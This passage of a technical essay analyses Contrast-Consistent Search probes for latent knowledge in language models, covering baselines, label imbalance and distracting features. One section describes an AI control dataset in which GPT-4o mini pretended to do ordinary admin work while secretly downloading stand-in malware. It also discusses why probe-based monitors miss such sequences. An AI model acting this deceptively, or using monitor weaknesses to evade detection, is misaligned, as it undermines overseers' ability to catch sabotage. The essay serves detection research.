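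A method can outperform the model's own answers just because it reads an earlier layer of the network. An early-exit baseline tests for this by applying the model's output weights to the activations of an intermediate layer and taking the "Yes" or "No" from there, without a probe. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) added early-exit baselines to the original Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) experiments to find out where CCS adds value. If an early exit does as well as CCS on the same layer, the gain over the model's answers is due to the layer.

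The largest gain in the original paper raises the same question. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa Amazon reviews with the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. CCS on the final token's activations reached 93.7%, while a calibrated score from the model's output at that token reached 71.6%. The activations clearly held information that this output did not show. But DeBERTa is trained to predict masked words, and no word was masked at that position, so the baseline was not a fair test of prompting. The experiment does show what Burns and colleagues intended, that CCS can work when outputs are uninformative, but the 22-point gap is little evidence of what a well-chosen prompt would miss.

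In GPT-J too, the performance of CCS depends on which layer it reads. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, added endings such as "That's right!" after the answer. CCS on the last layer then did much worse in some cases, while a probe trained with labels was unaffected. CCS was more robust when it read a layer eight layers earlier. The labelled probe's results show that the last layer still contained the information, but in those cases CCS, which uses no labels, no longer picked it out.

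### Choosing which group is "Yes"

CCS divides examples into two groups but doesn't determine which answer each group represents. Burns and colleagues computed test accuracy for both possible labellings and reported the higher one. This uses the test labels, but only to choose between the two labellings.

If a probe guesses at random, its number of correct answers out of 400 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The average distance from 200 is about 8, so choosing the better labelling raises expected accuracy from 50% to 52%. On COPA's 200 test examples, the gain is 2.8 points. For a probe that separates true from false well, the choice only determines which output counts as "true". It adds almost nothing through luck, since a lucky choice could hardly produce a score of 90%.

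Choosing whether to reverse a probe's answers can add more than two points to its accuracy when the probe has found something other than truth. If a feature agrees with the correct answer on 40% of a dataset, reversing it gives 60% accuracy. Zero-shot answers never get this benefit, because the meanings of "Yes" and "No" are fixed in advance. So the comparison favours CCS slightly on datasets where it does poorly and hardly at all where it does well.

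Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the two groups CCS finds is the true one. Suppose CCS puts two statements in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statements is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can judge such combinations. Bashkansky and colleagues used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Much of the later work still relies on labels. For example, Canavan and colleagues choose the direction that gives the higher AUROC.

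### Random probes

The better-labelling rule also applies to an untrained probe. Roger measured the accuracy of randomly initialized CCS probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%. On some of these easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75%.

A random direction θ is as likely as its opposite, −θ, and the two give opposite answers to every question. Without the choice of labelling, random probes would therefore average exactly 50%. With it, they would average about 52% if they were only guessing. The remaining 23 points depend on the activations. The differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ must form two groups, one for each correct answer, far enough apart for a typical random direction to partly separate them. In an extreme example that Roger gives in the comments on his post, every true statement has activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false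 one has (−1, −1, …, −1), so any single coordinate sorts them perfectly.

A score of 75% on such a dataset is thus no evidence that the CCS loss has found anything. Roger recommended using random probes, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, as the baseline for judging how well CCS singles out a good direction. Burns agreed in a reply to the post, but objected to the claim that CCS was better than random "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. In his example, random probes achieve 25 of the 45 points by which CCS beats guessing, but the other 20 points are still a large improvement. The 75% is not comparable to the average CCS score of 71.2%, which includes much harder datasets.

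The results from random probes suggested that many directions might work about equally well. Roger tested this by running CCS repeatedly, with each new direction at right angles to all earlier ones. For a probe trained on all of UnifiedQA's datasets, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after he excluded the first direction, and it declined slightly over 20 rounds. Roger concluded that finding the direction that represents the model's beliefs might be hard, since at least 20 candidates fit about equally well.

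Burns suggested instead that the 20 directions may all express the same division into true and false, since many different planes can separate two groups of points that lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. Another of Roger's experiments fits this view. When he removed the one direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, CCS and the labelled probe both fell to about 50% accuracy. Which reading is right depends on how often the 20 probes give different answers to the same question. If they nearly always agree, it makes little difference which one a researcher uses.

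Roger also found that CCS probes were often inconsistent, rating both texts in a pair as true or both as false. Their loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. Their accuracy stayed high because the answer depends only on which text in the pair gets the higher probability, so high accuracy doesn't show that the outputs behave like probabilities.

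### Principal components on the same contrast pairs

A principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues computed it for the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ and used it in place of the direction that CCS learns. They reasoned that the two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so truth should account for much of the variation in their differences. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 70.2% for a related method that looks for a direction along which the differences fall into two compact groups.

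Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with the observation that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the new loss function. He calculated that the two simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. He used averages of 69.2% and 69.8% for these methods, slightly lower than those in the current version of the CCS paper, which put both methods at between 98% and 99% of CCS's accuracy.

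However, a ratio of accuracies makes almost any two methods look similar. Calibrated zero-shot reaches 94% of CCS's accuracy, and random guessing reaches 70%. Comparing gains over calibrated zero-shot is more informative. CCS gains 4.0 points. The principal component gains 2.9 points with the current figures, or nearly three quarters as much, and 2.0 points with the figures Emmons used, or half as much. These results support a weaker version of his conclusion, that most of the gain does not need the CCS loss but the loss does contribute.

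The gap between CCS and the principal component varies by model. On RoBERTa, CCS scores below calibrated zero-shot, but the principal component beats calibrated zero-shot by 1.4 points and CCS by 3.6. The principal component trails CCS by just over three points on T5 and UnifiedQA and by more than 12 on T0. On UnifiedQA it also scores below calibrated zero-shot.

Principal components are also less different from CCS than they look. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, repeat an observation by Belrose and colleagues. If A = θ·φ⁺ and B = θ·φ⁻ are the scores of the two texts in a pair, then

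Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the principal component is the direction θ of fixed length that makes this as large as possible. The variances are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles the confidence term. The last part is large when the two texts tend to get scores of opposite sign, which resembles the consistency term. Subtracting one half of each pair from the other already builds in a form of consistency. The similar scores therefore show that this particular loss function is mostly unnecessary. They do not show that consistency is.

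Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on each term of the loss separately, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. On IMDb film reviews, full CCS reached 87%, confidence alone 81% and consistency alone 60%. The gap between the two terms is surprising because Burns and colleagues included the confidence term to rule out the solution in which the probe outputs 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem removed that solution by other means, and consistency alone still did badly. They attribute this to the confidence term pushing the probe towards directions with high variance, which principal component analysis also finds.

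Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and principal components gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, which is further evidence that the two methods find similar things. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). Higher agreement is only weak evidence about the loss, because any two methods that track the truth will tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

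There are settings in which the loss matters a great deal. Schouten and Bloem compared probes that read the answer word with probes that read the full stop after it. At the answer word, the principal component came within four points of the median CCS probe on eight of nine datasets. At the full stop, it failed on three datasets where CCS did well:

| Dataset | Median CCS accuracy | Top principal component | Best of the first five components |
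|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92% | 56% | 94% (the fourth) |
| Cities and their countries | 98% | 51% | 97% (the second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (the second) |

Truth was represented in all three cases, but another feature varied more. CCS found the right direction without labels, whereas choosing the second or fourth principal component would have required labels. In the experiments behind their average scores, Burns and colleagues put the answer at the end of the prompt and read the last token. Emmons's observation therefore holds for those scores, but not for every position in a text.

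### The most prominent feature

All the comparisons so far score a method by how often it agrees with the correct labels. High agreement does not establish that the probe responds to truth, because other features may agree with the labels too. Farquhar and colleagues show that the CCS loss does not distinguish between these features. For any property h of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give the "Yes" text probability h and the "No" text probability 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by giving h as its answer.

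A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss, if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. These theorems show only that such probes exist. Most of them may not be linear, and training may never find them. The probe CCS finds depends on which features are easy to find in the activations, and the loss does not guarantee that the probe will track truth.

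Farquhar and colleagues then ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and two versions of T5. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random after the answer in each contrast pair made from IMDb film reviews. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%. Principal components and a clustering method now sorted the texts mainly by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did too, some of them perfectly, but other CCS probes did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

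CCS can learn to detect the added word even though both texts in a pair end in it. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and have a high loss, but a probe can also detect a combination of words. If it gives a high probability to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", it is perfectly consistent, yet its answers depend only on the added word. Subtracting the averages does not prevent this, because these combinations are equally common in both halves of the pairs.

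Few real datasets contain anything like this, so another experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and added her opinion, which was randomly positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the answer word matches the word in Alice's opinion, which is a simpler explanation than the methods having found a representation of her beliefs.

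The effect depends on the model and on how obvious the distraction is. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods followed it. In a third experiment, Alice stated no opinion on the question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla reproduced her errors. Principal components and clustering mostly gave the correct topic, and so did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

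Farquhar and colleagues conclude that existing unsupervised methods do not discover knowledge, but the experiments support a narrower claim that the methods find the most prominent feature, which on ordinary film reviews is the one the labels describe. Probes trained with labels still worked well in all the experiments, so the distractions had not removed the information about the reviews, and the unsupervised methods lacked a way to pick the right feature.

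The wording of the prompt affected accuracy even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt asked for literal interpretation and careful research. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such details. Burns and colleagues, however, state in the original paper that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true. A possible reply is therefore that an instruction to be careful may cause the model to do so, which would change what there is to find. Even then, someone without labels cannot tell which prompt has this effect.

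Canavan and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They added distractions to solutions of school mathematics problems and compared CCS with zero-shot prompts, random probes, principal components and other methods. Adding a remark that someone agreed with the solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They then tested political statements without added distractions. When they asked in the prompt whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods, including prompts, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The problem therefore also affects some of the baselines.

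Standard datasets can contain such features without researchers noticing. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest contrast in Llama 2's activations on this dataset was between pleasant and unpleasant events. In one example, confronting a man who cut into a queue was at one end of this contrast and smiling at him was at the other. CCS did little better than guessing. The second-strongest direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, so the model did represent them, but less prominently than pleasantness.

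Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, trace the difficulty to the subtraction of averages. This step removes the most prominent feature of the contrast pairs, the difference between the two answer words, and CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the next most prominent. To address this, they group the pairs by similarity and normalise each group separately, which removes some of the competing features. Canavan and colleagues also tried this procedure and report that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

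Burns suggested that a model might represent several truth-like features, but only a few, such as what is true and what a person would say, so a little extra information could identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and that each set of beliefs would be as consistent as the truth. If they are right, adding more consistency conditions to the loss would not identify the truth.

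Based on these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity checks for new methods. A researcher adds a feature that is unrelated to the correct answer, then measures how well the method predicts both the feature and the answer. A method that has found truth should keep its accuracy on the answer and stay near 50% on the added feature. Farquhar and colleagues also report results from every random starting point instead of only the run with the lowest loss, which reveals cases where half of the probes find one feature and half find another. A method that passes the check with "Banana" and "Shed" could still fail with subtler distractions, but if it fails this check, a high score on the original dataset cannot be taken as a measure of knowledge.

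### What each comparison isolates

The averages that Burns and colleagues published can be arranged so that each step changes as little as possible:

| Step | Mean accuracy | Change | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zero-shot to calibrated zero-shot | 62.8% to 67.2% | +4.4 | A better threshold |
| Calibrated zero-shot to principal component | 67.2% to 70.1% | +2.9 | Contrast pairs and access to activations |
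| Principal component to CCS | 70.1% to 71.2% | +1.1 | The CCS loss function |
| CCS to supervised ceiling | 71.2% to 83.7% | +12.5 | Correct labels |

More than half of Contrast-Consistent Search's 8.4-point gain over raw answers comes from the threshold, and about an eighth comes from the loss function. The remaining 2.9 points are harder to attribute. They include the effect of reading activations instead of outputs, which an early-exit baseline would measure, and the small gain from choosing the better labelling. Random probes on the same ten datasets would show how much any direction gains from the contrast pairs, but Burns and colleagues did not run them.

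All of these steps use the same labels on the same texts, so none of them tests whether the direction represents truth. Testing that requires an experiment that separates truth from other prominent features. The sizes of the gains also hold only for balanced data, which calibrated zero-shot and CCS both assume.

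## Contrast-Consistent Search on unbalanced labels

Burns and colleagues used only balanced data, so their scores do not measure how Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) performs when one answer is more common than the other. Half of the texts in the contrast pairs are always true, but the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes" can vary. While trying to replicate the original experiments, Angsten and Hays noticed that CCS assumes this share is one half (*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, 2023). The assumption enters before training, when CCS subtracts each group's average from the model's representations of the "Yes" and "No" texts.

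### What the subtraction removes

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the last word, but on unbalanced data it also removes part of the difference between true and false. Suppose a model represents truth along a single axis, with true statements at +1 and false ones at −1, and let s be the share of questions whose answer is "Yes". Then a share s of the "Yes" texts is true, and a share 1 − s of the "No" texts. The two averages are

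"Yes" texts: s·(+1) + (1 − s)·(−1) = 2s − 1

"No" texts: (1 − s)·(+1) + s·(−1) = 1 − 2s

If s is 0.5, both are zero and the subtraction does no harm. If s is 0.8, they are 0.6 and −0.6. This gap comes from truth and not from the words "Yes" and "No", but CCS subtracts it anyway. For a question whose answer is "Yes", the difference within the pair becomes

φ⁺ − φ⁻ = [1 − (2s − 1)] − [−1 − (1 − 2s)] = 4(1 − s)

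and for a question whose answer is "No" it becomes

φ⁺ − φ⁻ = [−1 − (2s − 1)] − [1 − (1 − 2s)] = −4s

Before the subtraction, these differences were 2 and −2. They are still 4 apart, but zero is no longer halfway between them. When s is 0.9, the "Yes" questions are at 0.4 and the "No" questions are at −3.6, so the questions with the more common label are close to the cut-off.

Without noise, CCS would still answer every question correctly unless s were exactly 0 or 1. Real activations are noisy, and a little noise can push a value of 0.4 below zero. If the noise on the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is

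s·Φ(4(1 − s)) + (1 − s)·Φ(4s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table compares this with other cut-offs applied to the same noisy differences.

| Share of "Yes" (s) | "Yes" questions at | "No" questions at | Accuracy after mean subtraction | Forced 50/50 split | Always "Yes" | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% |
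| 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 83.0% | 70.0% | 80% | 98.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 69.0% | 60.0% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 | 52.1% | 51.0% | 99% | 99.7% |

AUROC stays at 99.8% in every row, even as accuracy falls to almost 50%. The subtraction shifts all the differences by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Subtracting the means is therefore a prior correction. It moves the cut-off on the original differences from 0 to their average, 4s − 2, as batch calibration does with Yes–No scores. Both methods have the flaw of requiring more evidence for the more common answer.

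CCS cannot skip the step, because the last word adds an unknown amount c to every original difference, making the average difference c + 4s − 2. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate this sum but not to separate c from 4s − 2. CCS treats the whole sum as the effect of the word, which is correct only if s is 0.5. Angsten and Hays conclude that CCS isn't truly unsupervised, since ensuring that a dataset is balanced requires labels.

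Calibrated zero-shot, as Burns and colleagues define it, uses the forced split. Based on the table, CCS would beat it by 9 points at s = 0.9 even if the scores from both methods were equally informative, because cutting at the mean happens to reduce accuracy less than cutting at the median. Neither method would match the 90% accuracy of always answering "Yes".

A dataset can be more imbalanced when there is less noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, accuracy at s = 0.9 would be 95%, because even the "Yes" questions, which are closer to zero, would average 1.6 standard deviations above it.

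### Why the learned offset does not help

The probe's learned offset b cannot move the cut-off back, because it cancels when CCS compares the two texts in a pair.

Scoring only one text of each pair would keep b in the rule, but a single offset still could not correct both the "Yes" and the "No" texts. Returning the values to +1 and −1 requires adding 2s − 1 to the "Yes" texts and subtracting it from the "No" texts, so an offset that corrects one half doubles the error in the other. Burns and colleagues also tested two alternatives to CCS, the top principal component and a search for two compact groups. Both also put their cut-off at zero after the "Yes" and "No" means are subtracted.

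The supervised ceiling avoids this problem because it is a logistic regression that predicts the answer directly from the activations of both texts, so its offset stays in the decision rule and the labels can set it. On unbalanced data, the gap between CCS and this ceiling would widen even if CCS had found a perfect direction. Part of the gap would then come from the cut-off rather than from knowledge that CCS failed to reach.

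Complete imbalance is worse, because the direction itself becomes hard to learn. If every answer is "Yes", all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, and the subtraction gives both groups the same average. In a post about their 2026 paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that a classifier with a convex loss could then do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Logistic regression has such a loss, so any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. With all weights at zero, the slope is proportional to the difference between the two group averages, which is now zero. Moving the weights therefore cannot lower the loss, even with correct labels for every text. The CCS loss is not convex, so CCS will still find some direction, but the averages no longer distinguish true texts from false ones.

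### How imbalance can change the direction

The calculation so far assumed that CCS had found the truth axis. On partly unbalanced data, the axis also becomes less prominent. The differences along it have an average of zero, so their variance, leaving out noise, is

s·[4(1 − s)]² + (1 − s)·(4s)² = 16s(1 − s)

This is 4 on balanced data, 1.44 at s = 0.9 and 0.16 at s = 0.99. The factor s(1 − s) also appears in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), which splits the total variance of a labelled dataset into variance within the classes and variance due to the distance between them. The between-class variance is proportional to this factor, so it is about 25 times smaller when one class makes up 1% of the data than when the classes are equal in size.

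A method that looks for high variance may then choose a direction other than truth. Suppose the texts also differ in an unrelated feature such as tone, which has a variance of 3 whatever the labels are. The truth axis, including noise, has a variance of 5 on balanced data, 3.56 at s = 0.8 and 2.44 at s = 0.9. The top principal component would therefore switch from truth to tone once "Yes" made up more than about 85% of the answers. AUROC would suddenly fall to about 50%, although the model's representation of truth had not changed.

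The CCS loss has a similar weakness, although CCS does not select for variance directly. In the one-axis example, the texts of each pair still lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, so the consistency term remains satisfied. But most pairs are now close to zero and get probabilities near 0.5, which raises the confidence term. With θ = 1, b = 0 and no noise, the average loss of the truth direction rises from 0.07 on balanced data to 0.18 at s = 0.9. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so the truth direction has lost much of its advantage. Another consistent feature with larger differences can now have a lower loss.

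Experiments by Schouten and Bloem support this account of the confidence term. They trained probes on IMDb film reviews and measured how closely each probe's direction matched the directions in which the activations vary most. Probes trained on the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Probes trained on the consistency term alone had almost no component along the directions of greatest variation. Schouten and Bloem did not deliberately unbalance their data, so these results are evidence about which directions CCS tends to find, and the effect of imbalance is an inference from them.

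### Film reviews and entailment

Angsten and Hays tested CCS on unbalanced labels, using some of the models and datasets from the original experiments. They discarded questions with one of the two answers until the rest had the imbalance they wanted, then measured accuracy and AUROC. On IMDb, both measures fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, an entailment dataset, the decline was somewhat smaller and became considerable at 10/90. They also describe CCS as surprisingly robust on some datasets.

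The fall in AUROC is more informative because a misplaced cut-off would not cause it. CCS probably also found a worse direction. Even with a fixed direction, AUROC could fall a little if examples are ranked by CCS's averaged probabilities, because σ flattens large scores and can change the order of some examples, but this seems unlikely to explain a considerable decline.

Discarding questions also leaves less training data. If there are 1,000 questions to start with, 500 with each answer, a 20/80 split leaves 625 and a 10/90 split leaves about 556. This probably matters little, since Burns and colleagues found that CCS could often do well with far fewer contrast pairs, and occasionally with just one.

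The reason the datasets differ is less clear. Less noise would make a dataset more robust, but IMDb, which is generally easier for CCS than RTE, lost accuracy sooner. RTE may have had less accuracy to lose, since CCS averaged only 54% on it in Schouten and Bloem's experiments with Llama 2, even without added imbalance. Or the datasets may differ in how prominent their competing features are, which would affect the direction more than the cut-off.

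### Mathematics solutions with unbalanced training data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026. They write that they know of no earlier work on steering language models without labels when the classes are unbalanced, although Angsten and Hays had studied the problem for CCS. Their methods score each statement without any written reasoning:

| Method | Source of the score | Role | Uses the unbalanced training set |
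|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one | Baseline | No |
| Random few-shot prompt | The same, after examples with random labels | Baseline | Yes |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | The same, after examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds | Unsupervised | Yes |
| Few-shot prompt with correct labels | The same, after correctly labelled examples | Ceiling | Yes |
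| Random probe | A random direction in the activations | Baseline | No |
| CCS and top principal component | A direction found without labels | Unsupervised | Yes |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A direction trained on labelled comparisons of numbers | Transfer | No |
| CCS plus easy-to-hard | A probe trained on both losses together | Combination | Yes |
| Ensembles | A weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | Unsupervised or combination | Yes |
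| Supervised probe | A direction trained on correct labels | Ceiling | Yes |

One version of the ensemble gives a probe a weight of +1 if it agrees with the other probes on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. The other version gives more weight to probes that rank the labelled comparisons of numbers well.

Canavan and colleagues made two choices using labels that a real user would not have. They applied the probes to the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary mathematics problems, and for the unsupervised probes they picked whichever orientation gave the higher AUROC. Both choices favour the probes, and the first favours CCS in particular.

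The experiments on unbalanced data use AUROC, which is unaffected by the misplaced cut-off, so any loss in performance they show comes from a worse direction. Someone who also needed yes-no answers would probably see a larger loss, because the cut-off would then matter too.

The first task used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a language model. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and the top principal component did significantly worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, as the theory predicts. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with balanced data or better.

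Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising, because the subtraction should remove information about truth in that case too. The one-axis example does not explain it either, since s(1 − s) is zero for both training sets. But that example places every false statement at exactly −1. A small model that does not work through the problem may represent some wrong solutions as much less convincing than others. These differences would remain after the subtraction and could lie along the truth axis. If the model represented all correct solutions as about equally convincing, a training set of only correct solutions would lack these differences. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

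This asymmetry matters when someone searches for rare failures among mostly good answers, because the training set is then almost all correct, and these probes did badly on such sets.

### Safe and malicious shell commands

The second task comes closer to that use. Canavan and colleagues took sequences of ten shell commands from an earlier experiment on controlling AI agents. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini tried to complete an ordinary system administration task. In the malicious ones, it pretended to do so while downloading a harmless stand-in for malware, which it ran on the tenth step. The dataset had 3,438 sequences, about two thirds of them safe, from 157 tasks. No task appeared in both the training and test sets. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, using the activations and answers of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

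When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. With the smaller model it reached 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data. The probe had learned its direction from comparisons of numbers, so the share of safe commands could not affect it. Learning from easy questions avoids the imbalance, but it works only if the direction carries over to the harder task, which here depended on the model.

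With the smaller model, CCS scored no higher than 0.75 even when half of the training sequences were safe, so that figure should not be taken as a measure of the harm done by imbalance. Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data to prominent features such as text length, and say that imbalance often reduced scores further. Safe and malicious sequences had similar average lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would have ranked them little better than chance. An unsupervised method trained only on safe sequences also has no malicious examples to learn from, and improving its mathematics would not change that.

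The dataset also contains a shortcut. A security system in the original experiment sometimes replaced suspicious commands with ones from a weaker model. Canavan and colleagues report that 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one such command, while none of the malicious ones did. A method that detected only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie in the other 42%, for an AUROC of 0.79. No method except the easy-to-hard probe reached that score with mostly safe training data. A probe trained with labels on balanced data could learn this cue, so a high ceiling on this dataset would not be clear evidence that the model recognises malicious intent.

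Even an AUROC of 0.87 is modest when malicious sequences are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. A threshold that catches 5 of the 10 would also flag about 55 safe sequences. With an AUROC of 0.75, catching 5 would mean flagging about 168 safe sequences.

### Prominent false cues and unanswerable questions

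Canavan and colleagues removed three conveniences of standard datasets, the first of which is balance. The second is that no feature stands out more than truth. Besides the added remarks and political statements already described, they tested comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The third convenience is that every question has an answer. To remove it, they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, and used the 70-billion-parameter model to score both. A good method would give the solutions extreme scores and the opinions scores in between. They measured how much of the variance in an equal mixture came from the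 mathematics scores, which is 50% if both kinds of text have the same distribution and approaches 100% if all the opinions score near the middle. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

### Rebalancing with rough labels

A user could balance the training set before running CCS. When labels exist, a standard way to do this is to oversample the rare class. When they don't, Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, and resampling the data to make these labels equally common. They did not test the idea, and they warn that the other two problems could interfere with it.

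Some arithmetic shows how accurate the rough labels would have to be. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious and the prompt labels 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 8 malicious sequences and 198 safe ones. If the user then draws equal numbers from the flagged and the unflagged sequences, the new training set is only about 2% malicious, because most of the flagged sequences are safe. The result is better when the imbalance is milder or the prompt more accurate:

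| Malicious share before | After, if 80% of rough labels are right | After, if 95% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

Rebalancing could therefore help with a 20/80 split, the point at which CCS's performance began to drop on IMDb. For rare events, it would need a prompt that is already very good at the task, which leaves less room for CCS to improve on it. Rebalancing is impossible if the training set contains no malicious examples.

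Resampling may also strengthen the wrong feature. If the prompt flags long or unusual commands, the new training set will contain many more of them, and the contrast between flagged and unflagged commands may become the most prominent one. CCS could then learn to reproduce the prompt's labels, including its errors. Comparing CCS with the prompt baseline would provide little evidence about latent knowledge, because the baseline would have influenced CCS's training data.

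Another option is to learn the direction on a different, balanced dataset. Burns and colleagues found that CCS transfers well between tasks. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, 0.6 points more than probes trained on each dataset separately. Training on balanced data would protect the direction from the imbalance, as it did for the easy-to-hard probe. But Burns and colleagues subtracted the averages of each test dataset separately, so the cut-off would still depend on the new questions being balanced. Using the averages from the balanced dataset instead would remove that dependence, provided that the words "Yes" and "No" shift the activations by the same amount in both datasets.

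## Image classifiers tested on balanced and unbalanced batches

Before anyone tested CCS on unbalanced labels, researchers had found that balanced tests can make a few-shot image classification method look better than it is. In few-shot classification, a system has to recognise new kinds of object from very few labelled images. A typical test has five classes, such as five species of bird, with one or five labelled images of each. The system must then sort 75 unlabelled images into those classes.

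A neural network trained on other classes first turns every image into a list of numbers, much like the activations that a probe reads. The simplest classifiers average the lists of each class's labelled images and assign every new image to the class with the nearest average. They classify each new image independently of the others. A batch, or "transductive", method sorts all 75 images together. This can help a lot when there is only one labelled image per class, because that image may be unusual and the unlabelled images show where the middle of the class lies.

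However, standard tests put exactly 15 images of each class in the batch, and a batch method can use that too. Hu, Gripon and Pateux (2020) acknowledged in *Leveraging the Feature Distribution in Transfer-based Few-Shot Learning* that most batch methods do this, including their own, PT-MAP. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2021) reported in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* that the best batch methods beat one-at-a-time methods by up to 10%, and asked how much of that lead came from the equal class sizes.

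### How two leading methods assume equal shares

PT-MAP fills in a table with one row per image and one column per class. Each entry is the fraction of an image that the method assigns to a class. Each row sums to one, because each image counts once. The columns also have a fixed sum, which is 15 each for 75 images and five classes. The method then recalculates each class's centre from these assignments, fills in the table again, and repeats. This is an example of optimal transport, which looks for the match between two sets of fixed totals that has the smallest total penalty.

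If 32 of the 75 images belong to one class, at least 17 images' worth of assignments must go to the wrong classes. If the final answers split evenly too, accuracy cannot exceed

Σ min(p_k, 1/K)

where K is the number of classes and p_k is the true share of class k. With two classes, this is the limit of 1 − |π − 0.5| that applies to a forced even split between "Yes" and "No".

The other method, TIM, has a softer preference for equal shares. It adjusts the class centres to reduce a loss with three parts:

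loss = error on the labelled images + H(Y|X) − λ·H(Y)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, so reducing it makes the method commit to an answer for each image. It could do that by putting every image in the same class. The last part discourages this by rewarding a high entropy H(Y) of the predicted class shares p̂, which means shares that are spread out. But

H(Y) = log K − KL(p̂ ‖ u)

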